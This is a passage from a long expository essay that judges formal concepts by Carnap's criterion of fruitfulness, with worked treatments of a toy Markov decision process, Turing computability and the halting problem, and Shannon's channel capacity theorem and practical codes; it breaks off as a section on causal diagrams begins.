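# Formal concepts of agency and the theorems they have yielded, judged by Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness

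## What Carnap meant by a fruitful concept, and how to test for it

In the everyday sense, an agent is something that acts to bring about one outcome rather than another. People are agents, most people would say cats are too, and thermostats are debatable. Since the 1940s, economists, control engineers and computer scientists have proposed exact definitions to replace this loose idea. One defines an agent as a maximizer of expected utility, another as a controller that steers a system towards a target, and a third as a set of options laid out in a table against everything the environment might do. Researchers have proved many theorems about these formal concepts, but they disagree about how much the theorems are worth.

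The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a member of the Vienna Circle who later worked in the United States, used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a precise one. He held that scientists and philosophers who do this should judge the new concept partly by its fruitfulness, which means roughly how many general laws or theorems it makes possible. His fullest account of explication is in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). In that book he looked for a precise concept of the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis.

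### Explication and its four criteria

Explication starts from a concept already in use, the explicandum, and ends with an exact one, the explicatum. The explicator first makes the old concept as clear as informal remarks and examples can make it, then gives explicit rules for a new concept within a system of scientific concepts. Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the chapter's Czech edition, used salt as an illustration. Someone might first explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the broad class of compounds that chemists call salts. This clarifies the question, and the second step answers it with the concept of sodium chloride. Carnap thought that philosophers often skip the first step. They begin to answer questions about what causality, life or justice is without checking that the words are clear enough to start from, and it is easy to make the same mistake with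 "What is an agent?"

Because the explicandum is vague, nobody can prove that an explicatum is the correct one. Carnap concluded that "right" and "wrong" make no good sense here, and that one should ask only whether an explicatum is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. He set four requirements, each of which a concept can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Similarity. In most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. Carnap did not ask for a close match and permitted considerable differences.
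2. Exactness. The rules for using the new concept, for instance a definition, have an exact form that ties it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness. The new concept helps people to formulate many universal statements.
4. Simplicity. The new concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Simplicity is by far the least important criterion and matters mainly when two candidates do about equally well on the other three. Those three can conflict, and Carnap's favourite example shows how he thought such conflicts should be resolved.

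As Carnap reconstructed its early use, the word "fish" meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled *piscis*, that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, and so excludes whales. He held that zoologists had changed a rule of language rather than corrected a factual error, since it was right to call a whale a fish under the old meaning, though factual discoveries motivated the change. He thought they could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, doubts this, since a definition by habitat would have to deal with animals that live in the sea only some of the time. Zoologists chose the narrower concept because it supports a larger number of general statements. Animals that share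 cold blood, a backbone and gills have many other properties in common, while animals that merely live in water have far fewer. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, points out that biologists today exclude whales mainly on grounds of descent, so the example is dated, but it still illustrates Carnap's point.

The same holds for numerical concepts such as temperature. "Hot" and "cold" sort things into classes, "warmer than" compares them, and temperature gives each a number. Carnap asked only that in most cases, if one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. If someone enters a moderately heated room first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside, it feels warmer the second time, even though the thermometer shows the same temperature. People don't reject the concept of temperature because of this. They have grown used to trusting the thermometer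 over what they feel, and now say they were mistaken about the room.

### Two kinds of fruitfulness

Carnap called a concept fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", meaning "empirical laws in the case of a nonlogical concept" and "logical theorems in the case of a logical concept". *Piscis* and temperature are nonlogical concepts, so observation can refute the laws stated with them, whereas logical theorems follow by proof. Whether agency is a logical or a nonlogical concept is disputed, since a definition of "agent" can look like a piece of mathematics or like a claim about a class of things in the world.

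Carnap wrote that a concept is more fruitful the more connections people can draw between it and other concepts on the basis of observed facts. He valued laws because he thought that explaining a fact means deducing it from premises that include at least one law, and that predicting a fact means doing much the same before it happens. A concept that yields laws therefore serves both purposes, as Österblom notes. Anyone who rejects that account of explanation has less reason to accept the criterion as it stands.

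Exactness does not guarantee fruitfulness. Carnap observed that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by a precise test, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped it. Yet in 1963, answering his critic P. F. Strawson, he called greater precision the only essential requirement of an explicatum. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, relies on Carnap's fish example rather than this remark. Even if *piscis* were exactly as vague as "fish", its adjusted boundary would make it the better concept, so an explicatum need only be no vaguer than what it replaces. Justus holds that precision matters because it usually brings fruitfulness.

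The demand for new theorems also distinguishes explication from definition as logicians usually understand it. They treat a definition as an abbreviation, which should not let anyone prove anything new except statements that contain the defined word. Carnap, however, wanted concepts that lead to new results. Justus traces this attitude to Carnap's teacher Gottlob Frege, who thought that a good definition in mathematics extends knowledge by drawing new boundaries.

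Carnap's own work on confirmation gives an example of such a result. Carl Hempel had started from assumptions that each sound like a truism and derived the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Carnap distinguished two concepts of confirmation. In the absolute sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when the probability of H given E, P(H | E), exceeds some threshold. In the incremental sense, E confirms H when E raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one concept and some for the other, and the absurd conclusion follows only if someone mixes the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement to its entry on Carnap counts the explication among the successes of formal epistemology, but notes that critics have attacked it and others have since refined it.

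### Why a count of theorems will not do

Later philosophers have mostly accepted the spirit of the criterion but disputed its wording. One complaint is that a concept's fruitfulness depends on what it is wanted for. Justus shows this with ecological stability. Ecologists who build mathematical models often use Lyapunov stability, which means that a community is stable at an equilibrium if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a community starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it thereafter. Field ecologists often prefer David Tilman's measure, the expected total biomass of the community's species divided by the standard deviation of that total. Both definitions are exact. A large body of mathematics applies to Lyapunov stability, but ecologists rarely have accurate models of real communities, and without one they would have to watch a community indefinitely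 to check that the condition holds. Tilman's measure can be estimated directly from repeated surveys. Neither is the true concept of stability, and a modeller and a field worker could reasonably disagree about which is more fruitful.

On De Benedetto's reading in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (2023), a fruitful concept connects with other scientific concepts so that a theory can express as many generalizations as possible. But the adequacy of any explication depends on the goals of the people who make it, and several rivals can be equally adequate for the same explicandum. People also go on using the old concept to judge the new one. For Brun, adequacy depends on the theory that will use the concept. Botanists exclude strawberries from the berries and include aubergines and bananas, which suits botany but would be useless in a kitchen. He adds that fruitfulness competes with other criteria,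 such as explanatory power and help with practical decisions, and that nobody should assume it outweighs them.

Two proposals replace Carnap's wording. Philip Kitcher argued in 2008 that large parts of science, including biology, do not chiefly aim at laws, and that a fruitful concept is one that helps to answer significant questions. Mark Pinder instead requires progress towards relevant theoretical goals, with the explicator's own goals determining what is relevant. Österblom objects that such criteria give little help to someone designing a concept now, and that they disconnect explication from the features that made past concepts succeed. He has a point about design, but it matters much less when judging concepts that have been in use for decades, because they have a record to examine. Pinder's criterion is harder to apply to a record than Kitcher's. Although Pinder denies that anything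 goes, an inventor whose goal was to prove theorems about a definition would do well by his criterion as soon as the theorems were proved.

The other complaint is that universal statements are too easy to produce. Erik Olsson points out that Carnap did not require them to be true, so that, read literally, "any old universal statement will do". Österblom replies that Carnap surely had statements of some theoretical standing in mind, and that people find out whether an empirical law is true only later, by testing its predictions. This reply works for empirical laws. But requiring truth does not rule out any logical theorems, since every theorem is true of whatever its definition covers, and any definition, however useless, has infinitely many consequences.

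### A cat with three states and two actions

A very simple example of an agent shows how easy a theorem can be to prove, and it introduces the vocabulary that most of the later work shares. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and transition probabilities, in which a reward function scores the states and an agent picks the actions. For example, a cat in a house can be in one of three states, the hall, the garden or the cellar, and has two actions, left and right. From the hall, right takes the cat to the garden. Left pushes at the stiff cellar door, which opens half the time and lets the cat in; otherwise the cat stays in the hall. From the garden, right keeps the cat there and left takes it back to the hall. The cellar door shuts behind the cat, and neither action gets it out. After each move, the cat collects a reward for the state it is in, 0 for the hall, 1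 for the garden and 2 for the cellar, where the mice are.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. With three states and two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies that depend only on the current state. The agent is whatever supplies the policy. The model doesn't refer to beliefs, desires or a brain, so a lookup table can be the agent just as a cat can.

The cat starts in the hall with two moves. Under the policy "always right", it spends both in the garden and earns 2. Under "always left", the door opens on the first push half the time, and the cat earns 2 on each move, for a total of 4. Otherwise it is still in the hall with one move left, and a second push earns 1 on average. The expected total is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, and no policy does better. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance on a task, so "always right" has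 a regret of 0.5 and "always left" has a regret of zero.

Now let the cellar be worth c instead of 2, and let the cat have T moves. Staying in the garden earns T. If the cat pushes the door first and it opens, the cat earns Tc. If the door sticks, the cat can still earn T − 1 in the garden with its remaining moves. The average is ½Tc + ½(T − 1), which is more than T exactly when c is greater than 1 + 1/T. At or below that value, trying the door is even worse with fewer moves left, so the cat loses nothing by giving up after one failure. With two moves the cellar has to be worth more than 1.5, and with ten moves more than 1.1.

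This is an exact, universal and true statement about agents, and anyone could easily prove a similar one for every floor plan. Taken literally, Carnap's wording therefore makes the cat a very fruitful concept.

### Five questions

Counting theorems cannot separate the cat's theorem from results that people rightly admire, so the test from here on consists of five questions. They come from what the main results about three precise concepts have in common, and are not Carnap's own. Hardly anyone disputes the fruitfulness of these concepts: computability, the capacity of a communication channel, and the do-calculus (a set of rules for reasoning about cause and effect).

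1. Prior question: does the theorem answer a question that people had already asked?
2. Sharp limit: does it mark a limit, with results on both sides?
3. Stability: does it survive changes in the arbitrary choices of the definition?
4. Reuse by others: have other people proved or built things with it?
5. Contact with real systems: does anything about real systems follow from it?

The cat example doesn't answer a prior question, since nobody had wondered how good a cellar must be. The question has to be on record before the theorem, preferably in somebody else's words, because an inventor can always word a question afterwards so that the theorem answers it. Strawson made a related complaint against Carnap, that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the typical philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many of those problems came from loose language, and that a clearer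 problem may properly replace them. Sometimes that is true, as in his treatment of Hempel's paradox. But people who wanted to know whether machines will pursue goals still have no answer if they are given a theorem about something else with the same name.

The cat example does well on the test of a sharp limit. Above 1 + 1/T the best first move is pushing the door, and below it the best is the garden, so the theorem covers every case. Results on computability and channel capacity also combine a proof of what is possible up to the limit with a proof that nothing works beyond it. A theorem that gives only a sufficient condition leaves open how many cases fall outside it, and the condition may almost never hold.

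Most of the cat's theorem fails the test of stability. The limit depends on the number of moves and on a door that opens exactly half the time, both chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. If those vary, the only result left is that the cellar must be worth more than the garden, which hardly needed a proof. If several explicata can be equally adequate, as De Benedetto and Brun hold, then a theorem that is true of one and false of the others reflects someone's choice between them.

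Of the five questions, the one about reuse by others is closest to Carnap's own idea that a fruitful concept has many connections. Reuse also takes the longest to show, so a lack of it counts less against a concept from 2025 than against one from 1976. All five questions are drawn from famous successes, so they favour similar work. Work that clears up a confusion about agency without proving anything might still be a good explication on Brun's wider list of virtues.

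To apply a formal theory to real systems, someone has to connect its symbols with observable things, as the thermometer does for temperature. The cat's theorem holds for any three states arranged in that way, but applying it to a real cat requires finding out what the cat's states are and how much it values mice. Ecologists have the same problem with Lyapunov stability. The mathematics is sound, but they seldom have enough field data to apply it. Whether a theory of agents should have to meet this requirement depends on whether agency is a logical or an empirical concept, which researchers were still debating in 2026.

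## Computability and channel capacity, 1936 to 1948

People followed mechanical methods, such as long multiplication, long before anyone defined them. Logicians call a method effective if it has finitely many exact instructions, ends after finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper without insight or ingenuity. Jack Copeland lists these conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), and notes that such a list leaves the demand for "no insight" unexplicated. The vagueness usually did no harm, because a mathematician can show that a method exists by presenting it and letting others try it. Showing that no method exists requires a definition of what counts as one. By the 1920s several mathematicians suspected that no effective method could solve a famous problem.

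### Hilbert's decision problem

In May 1921 Heinrich Behmann, who worked under David Hilbert in Göttingen, lectured on what he called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. Mancosu and Zach (2015), who published the text in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem*, think it may contain the first public use of the word. Behmann observed that the rules of logic specify "only what one may do, and not what one should do". He wanted rules that fixed the whole calculation, so that anyone could work out in finitely many steps whether a given assertion was correct.

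Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave the problem its standard form in a 1928 textbook, where they called it the main problem of mathematical logic. It asks for a method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its symbols stand for. First-order logic is the language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is", applied to individual things and the relations between them. For example, "everything is either F or not F" is valid, but "something is F" is not. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that the valid formulas are exactly those that have a proof from the standard axioms, so one could equally ask for a method that determines whether a formula has a proof. The answer mattered to much of mathematics, because if a theory rests on finitely many first-order axioms, a conjecture follows from them exactly when the single formula "if the axioms hold, the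 conjecture holds" is valid.

Logicians already had methods for parts of the language. Truth tables work for formulas without "for all" or "there is". Leopold Löwenheim and, independently, Behmann found methods for formulas that mention properties ("x is red") but no relations ("x is heavier than y"). With k properties there are only 2^k kinds of thing, so if such a formula fails anywhere, it fails for some collection of at most 2^k things. The method now in textbooks is to check all of those collections. Others found methods for formulas in which "for all" and "there is" occur only in certain patterns.

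Nobody had a method for the whole language, and opinion was divided on whether one existed. Copeland quotes both sides in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hilbert expected a method, while John von Neumann expected none but admitted in 1927 that "no clue whatsoever exists how such an undecidability proof would have to be conducted". G. H. Hardy also expected none, and thought this fortunate because a mechanical set of rules for all problems would put mathematicians out of work. Carnap wrote in 1935 that Gödel's recent incompleteness theorems made the search look hopeless. Still, nobody had proved that no method existed, and such a proof required an exact concept of a method.

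### Turing's machines

Alan Turing supplied that concept in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He described a machine that works on a tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes on the square, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Any such table defines a Turing machine.

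Turing's first example is a machine with four states, A to D, that prints 0 and 1 alternately with a blank after each. In state A it prints 0, moves right and enters B. In B it moves right and enters C. In C it prints 1, moves right and enters D, and in D it moves right and returns to A.

Turing argued that such machines can carry out every effective method. He considered a person doing sums, which is what "computer" meant in 1936. Such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and pass through only finitely many states of mind. Written notes can replace the states of mind if the person stops after every step and leaves instructions for the next. A machine can copy each of these features, so it can do whatever the person does. Turing called this argument an appeal to intuition. Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing,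 so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. The logician Robin Gandy thought Turing had argued too briefly that any calculation on a two-dimensional page can be done on a tape.

Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, and hence as a number. He then gave the table of a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and imitates that machine. A machine can therefore take another machine, or itself, as input, and the proof that follows depends on this.

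### No program can tell which programs stop

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop on that input or run forever. A standard proof shows that no program can do this.

1. Suppose that there is such a program, H. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes, with the answer "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it doesn't.
2. Build a new program, D, that contains H. Given a program p, D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is the text of p itself. If the answer is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If it is "no", D stops.
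3. Run D on the text of D. If D stops, then H must have answered "no", which means that D doesn't stop. If D runs forever, then H must have answered "yes", which means that D does stop.

Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal of a table. The table has a row for every program and a column for every program's text, and each cell records whether the program stops or runs forever on that text. On the diagonal, each program is run on its own text. D therefore differs from every row in at least one place, although D is a program and should have a row of its own.

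This argument is not in Turing's 1936 paper, though many books credit it to that paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper doesn't even contain the word "halt". Turing wanted to compute the digits of real numbers, which never end, so his machines are meant to run forever. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and proved that no machine can pick out the circle-free ones. Suppose that one could. Then another machine could go through all the numbers in order, find those that describe circle-free machines, and, for each r, compute and print the r-th digit of the r-th such machine. Every test would finish, so this machine would be circle-free. But it would eventually reach its own number. To find its own r-th digit, it would have to imitate itself up to the point where it looks for that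 digit, and it would never get any further. Turing chose this proof over a shorter one, which flips digits along the diagonal, because he feared that the shorter one would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

He then proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine M will ever print a 0. Suppose some machine could. Let M1 be M with the first 0 it prints replaced by another symbol, M2 be M with the first two replaced, and so on. A machine G could test M, M1, M2 and the rest in turn, and print a 0 only if it found one that never prints a 0. G would then print a 0 exactly when M prints finitely many 0s, so testing G would show whether M prints infinitely many. Doing the same for 1s would show whether M is circle-free, which no machine can determine.

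The printing problem and the halting problem are almost the same, since anyone can alter a program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially" proved the halting theorem. They find its familiar version in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

### From machines to logic

Turing used a reduction to connect the printing problem, which is about machines, to Hilbert's problem about logic. A reduction is a mechanical procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If no method solves the first problem, none can solve the second, because applying the reduction and then a method for the second would solve the first.

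For each machine M, Turing wrote a formula of the form "if these premises hold, then at some moment some square bears a 0". The premises state that there is a first moment, that every moment has a next one, that the tape starts blank, and that M starts in its initial state. For each line of M's table, a further premise fixes what changes from one moment to the next. If M prints a 0, writing out its run step by step gives a proof of the formula. Conversely, if the formula has a proof, it is true on every reading of its symbols, including the intended one, so M prints a 0. A method for determining which formulas have proofs would therefore solve the printing problem, which is unsolvable, so no such method exists. Turing's formula contained some formal errors, which he repaired in a correction soon afterwards. Alonzo Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier by a different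 route.

Turing noted that his formulas can all be written with every "for all" and "there is" at the front in a fixed order: "for all", "there is", "for all", and then several more instances of "there is" (four, according to his correction). The decision problem is therefore unsolvable even for formulas of this pattern, although the methods of the 1920s still solve it for some neighbouring patterns.

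### Word problems and polynomial equations

Reductions also settled questions in fields that had nothing to do with machines. Early in the twentieth century, Axel Thue and Max Dehn independently posed the word problem. It starts with a set of letters and a finite list of equations between strings of them, such as ab = ba. Either side of an equation can be replaced with the other wherever it occurs in a string, and the problem is to decide whether one given string can be turned into another this way. If the only letters are a and b and the only equation is ab = ba, this is easy, because two strings can be turned into each other exactly when they contain the same number of each letter.

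In 1947 Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved that, for some lists of equations between strings, no general method can decide whether two strings are equal. A machine can be encoded in such equations by writing the contents of its tape as a string, with a letter for its current state just before the scanned square. Suppose a line of the machine's table reads "in state q, scanning 0, write 1, move right and enter state r". This becomes the equation q0 = 1r, which turns 01q01 into 011r1, as the machine would. Once the machine reaches its final state, further equations allow everything but the letter for that state to be erased, so the machine stops exactly when its starting string equals that single letter. Unlike the machine's steps, equations can also be applied backwards, but this adds no false equalities, because the machine has only one next step from any situation.

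In a group, every letter also has an inverse that cancels it, which makes the encoding much harder. Pyotr Novikov published a proof for groups in 1955, and William Boone found another a few years later. Topologists care about this case because deciding whether a loop in a space can shrink to a point is a word problem for a group.

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, is older than the decision problem. It asks for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists, completing work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Their proof shows how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. *Real Computational Universality* describes these two problems' connection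 with computing as a considerable surprise, since both arise in pure mathematics. The restriction to whole numbers is essential, because Alfred Tarski had found a method for the same question about real numbers. Mathematicians were still adding to the list of unsolvable problems decades later, for instance in *Undecidability of the stabilizer and zero-in-the-corner problems for matrix groups* (2024).

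### Three definitions of the same functions

Church's first candidate for an exact concept of computability was λ-definability, which treats a computation as repeated substitution in a simple notation for functions. His second was recursiveness, based on a definition by Gödel, in which equations fix each value of a function in terms of values already found. Church and Kleene proved that the same functions on the positive integers satisfy both definitions. Turing read about Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for print, and added an appendix showing that his machines compute the same functions.

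The proof has two halves. In the first, a machine works through all the expressions into which a λ-expression converts, one after another, until it reaches the one that represents the answer. In the second, one numbers all the situations a machine can be in. The rule that leads from each number to the next is simple enough to write as a λ-expression, and applying it repeatedly reproduces the machine's whole run.

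The equivalence did not persuade everyone at once. According to Kleene, Gödel called Church's use of λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the claim only after he saw Turing's analysis. Post complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, and so hidden the need to keep testing it. The hypothesis, now called the Church-Turing thesis, is that these functions are all the ones people can compute by an effective method. Kleene held that nobody could prove it, because the notion of an effective method is vague. Carnap would say the same of any explication. In 2013 Saul Kripke argued that the thesis can be proved if one accepts that a computation is a special kind of deduction. None of the doubters could point to a function that people can compute by rote and machines cannot.

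Gödel explained the importance of the equivalence in a 1946 lecture, which Kennedy (2013) quotes in *Formalism Freeness*. He said that people had given an "absolute" definition of an interesting notion, one that does not depend on the formalism chosen. Provability does depend on the formalism, since a statement may have a proof in one system of axioms and none in another.

### Sending messages through noise

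Channel capacity came from engineering. In the 1920s Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, at the American telephone company AT&T, studied how fast a line can carry signals. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories extended this work to account for noise and the statistics of messages. He described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message chosen at another.

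The binary symmetric channel is a simple model of a noisy line. The sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the other digit with some fixed probability, here 0.11, independently for each digit. The obvious way to reduce errors is to send every digit three times and have the receiver take a majority vote, which lowers the error rate from 11% to about 3.4%. Sending each digit five times lowers it to about 1.1%, but the line then carries only a fifth as many message digits. With repetition, the error rate can approach zero only if the transmission rate does too.

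Shannon's theory starts with a measure of uncertainty. If a random quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time has an entropy of 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5 bits. Entropy also limits compression. A long run of tosses of this coin can be recorded in about half a bit per toss, and no scheme that reliably recovers the tosses can do better.

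Let X be what the sender transmits and Y what the receiver gets. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once someone knows Y. The mutual information is the amount by which Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The capacity C of a channel is the largest value of I(X; Y) that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input. For the binary symmetric channel, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about whether the digit flipped, which is about 0.5 bits however often the sender uses each input. H(Y) is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, so C is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per use.

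### Why half a bit is the limit

Shannon proved that people can communicate at any rate below a channel's capacity with a probability of error as small as they like, and that above capacity they can't. His proof of the first half is unusual because he constructs no particular code.

Suppose the sender wants to convey 400 bits in every 1,000 uses of the channel, a rate of 0.4. For each of the 2^400 possible messages, someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down the result as the codeword. Sender and receiver both have the complete list. The receiver compares the 1,000 digits it receives with every codeword and, if exactly one differs from them in at most 140 places, picks that one.

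This can fail in two ways. First, the noise can flip more than 140 digits. It flips 110 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so this happens between one and two times in a thousand. Second, a wrong codeword can also differ from the received string in at most 140 places. Fewer than 2^585 of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 digits are that close, so a random codeword is one of them with probability below 2^−415. There are fewer than 2^400 wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them is that close is below 2^−15, about one in 33,000. In all, the receiver decodes fewer than two in a thousand 400-bit blocks incorrectly. Repeating each digit five times gets more than one digit in a hundred wrong, at half the rate.

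Longer blocks reduce the chance of error further. As the number of digits n grows, the proportion of flips gets closer to 0.11, so the receiver can use a tighter tolerance, and about 2^(0.5n) strings lie within it. With 2^(Rn) codewords, the chance of a false match is about 2^(−n(0.5 − R)), which shrinks towards zero for every rate R below 0.5. All these figures are averages over the possible lists of codewords. At least one list must do as well as the average, so a good code exists, although the proof does not identify it.

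The second half of the theorem, the converse, is that no code is reliable at rates above capacity. Each codeword leads to about 2^(0.5n) likely received strings. There are only 2^n strings altogether, so at most about 2^(0.5n) codewords can have non-overlapping sets of likely strings. A more exact argument uses uncertainty. The uncertainty about a message sent at rate R is nR bits, and n uses of the channel can remove at most nC of them. At a rate of 0.6, at least a sixth of the uncertainty remains, whatever the code. By an inequality due to Robert Fano, the receiver must therefore get at least about one message in six wrong on long blocks. Jacob Wolfowitz later showed that above capacity the probability of error approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

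### Codes that engineers could build

No receiver can compare a received signal with each of 2^400 codewords, so in 1948 engineers had a target but no practical way to reach it. They needed codes that behaved much like random ones but had enough structure to be decoded quickly.

Robert Gallager, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in the early 1960s. The sender adds check digits so that many small groups of digits each have an even sum. The receiver starts with a probability for every digit and repeatedly revises it using the groups that contain the digit. This took too much computation for the machines of the time, and most researchers forgot about the codes. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which encode the message twice, the second time in shuffled order. Two decoders then pass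 their estimates back and forth. On the standard channel for radio signals, turbo codes worked within about half a decibel of Shannon's limit, needing about 12% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Their success revived interest in LDPC codes, and by 2001 researchers had designed some that, by calculation, would need about 0.1% more power than the minimum when used with very long blocks.

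In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, the first codes proved to reach the capacity of every channel like the one above with a fast decoder. In the simplest case, the sender transmits two digits, u and v, over two uses of a channel with a capacity of 0.5 bits per use. The sender puts the sum of u and v (counting 1 + 1 as 0) through one use and v through the other. The receiver first works out u from both outputs, then uses u to help work out v. The two uses still carry 1 bit in total, but u now accounts for about 0.29 of it and v for about 0.71. Repeating this step on the results drives the information carried by almost every digit towards 0 or 1 bit, and the share of digits that end up near 1 equals the capacity. The sender puts the message in those digits and fixed values in the rest.

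### Both cases against the five questions

The decision problem clearly predated the concept that settled it. It had a name, and people had disagreed in print about the answer. Gödel's incompleteness theorem already implied that the problem was unsolvable, as Davis noticed in 1965, but the claim that no method exists still needs a concept of a method, and Gödel did not trust any such concept until he saw Turing's. Shannon's case is less clear. Engineers had asked how much a line could carry, but nobody seems to have asked at what rate it could transmit with errors made as rare as desired, because repetition made it look as if that rate had to be zero. Shannon himself said that his theory did not address information in the sense of meaning, and Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed a separate theory of semantic information in 1952.

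A channel's capacity is a single number, and reliable communication is provably possible at every rate below it and impossible at every rate above it. No comparable number separates computable problems from uncomputable ones, and mathematicians have had to find that boundary case by case. In first-order logic, whether a general method can decide if formulas are valid depends on the patterns of "for all" and "there is" they use. In Hilbert's tenth problem, no general method can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, but one exists for real numbers. For some uncomputable problems, a "yes" answer can always be confirmed. Running a program will confirm that it stops if it does, and a program that returns to an earlier state must run forever, so the difficulty lies only with programs that run forever without repeating a state.

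**Stability.** Both concepts do very well here, with exceptions. Because the three definitions of computability are equivalent, the halting theorem doesn't depend on tapes or squares. But the equivalence covers only which functions are computable, and some results depend on how machines represent their inputs. Hamkins and Nenu show this with Turing's definition of a computable number as one whose digits a machine can print. No single program can add every pair of such numbers. If two numbers begin 0.222… and 0.777…, their sum begins with 0.9 or 1.0 depending on digits the program hasn't yet seen. The modern definition represents a number by ever closer fractions instead of digits. It admits exactly the same numbers and makes adding them easy.

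Shannon defined capacity by a formula, and the theorem shows that the formula gives the highest rate of reliable communication. Two ideas with quite different definitions therefore coincide, much as Turing's and Church's do. The result depends on exactly what "reliable" means. If the receiver must make no errors at all, rather than as few as one likes, the capacity of the binary symmetric channel drops from half a bit to zero, since any string can turn into any other. If an opponent who knows the code chooses which 11% of the digits to flip, no code reaches half a bit, and the exact limit remains unproved after decades of work.

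Post, Markov, Novikov, Boone and Matiyasevich all used computability to answer questions that Turing hadn't asked. Reductions also made the concept easy to reuse, since each problem shown to be unsolvable can be used to prove others unsolvable. Reuse of channel capacity has been slower but more tangible. Fourth-generation mobile phones use turbo codes, and fifth-generation phones use LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control signals.

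**Contact with real systems.** The universal machine is a simple model of nearly every modern computer, with the program in memory alongside the data. The halting theorem applies less directly. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could detect an endless run by waiting for the same state to occur twice, although with only 300 bits of memory this could take more than 10^90 steps. Engineers also have tools that prove that many useful programs stop, and the theorem implies only that every such tool must leave some programs undecided. To apply Shannon's theorem, an engineer has to measure the noise and check that it behaves like the channel in the theorem, for example that bit flips don't come in bursts. This requires less than applying Lyapunov stability in ecology. The engineer can then calculate how far an existing code falls short of the best possible one.

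## Causal diagrams and the do-calculus, 1995 to 2006

The most reliable way to measure the effect of a treatment is to assign it at random. When statisticians can't do that, they have to work with records of what people chose. The statistician William Cochran gave a classic example. Farmers use soil fumigants to raise oat yields by killing eelworms, and a researcher wants to know how much this helps. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and they choose based on how bad the eelworms were last year, which nobody measured. Fumigated plots therefore differ from the others before the treatment starts. The researcher can count the eelworms in soil samples before the treatment, after it and at the end of the season, but needs to know whether these counts are enough to work out the effect.

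People had worked on such questions for decades. Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes in 1921, and economists in the 1940s wrote equations to describe what would happen if someone intervened. From 1974 Donald Rubin and others stated conditions for estimating a treatment's effect from observational data, but checking them meant judging how people would have fared under treatments they never received. Nobody had a general method for deciding whether a given set of assumptions was enough to estimate an effect from such data. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), the computer scientist Judea Pearl offered a formal language for the problem and three rules for solving it.

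### Seeing and setting

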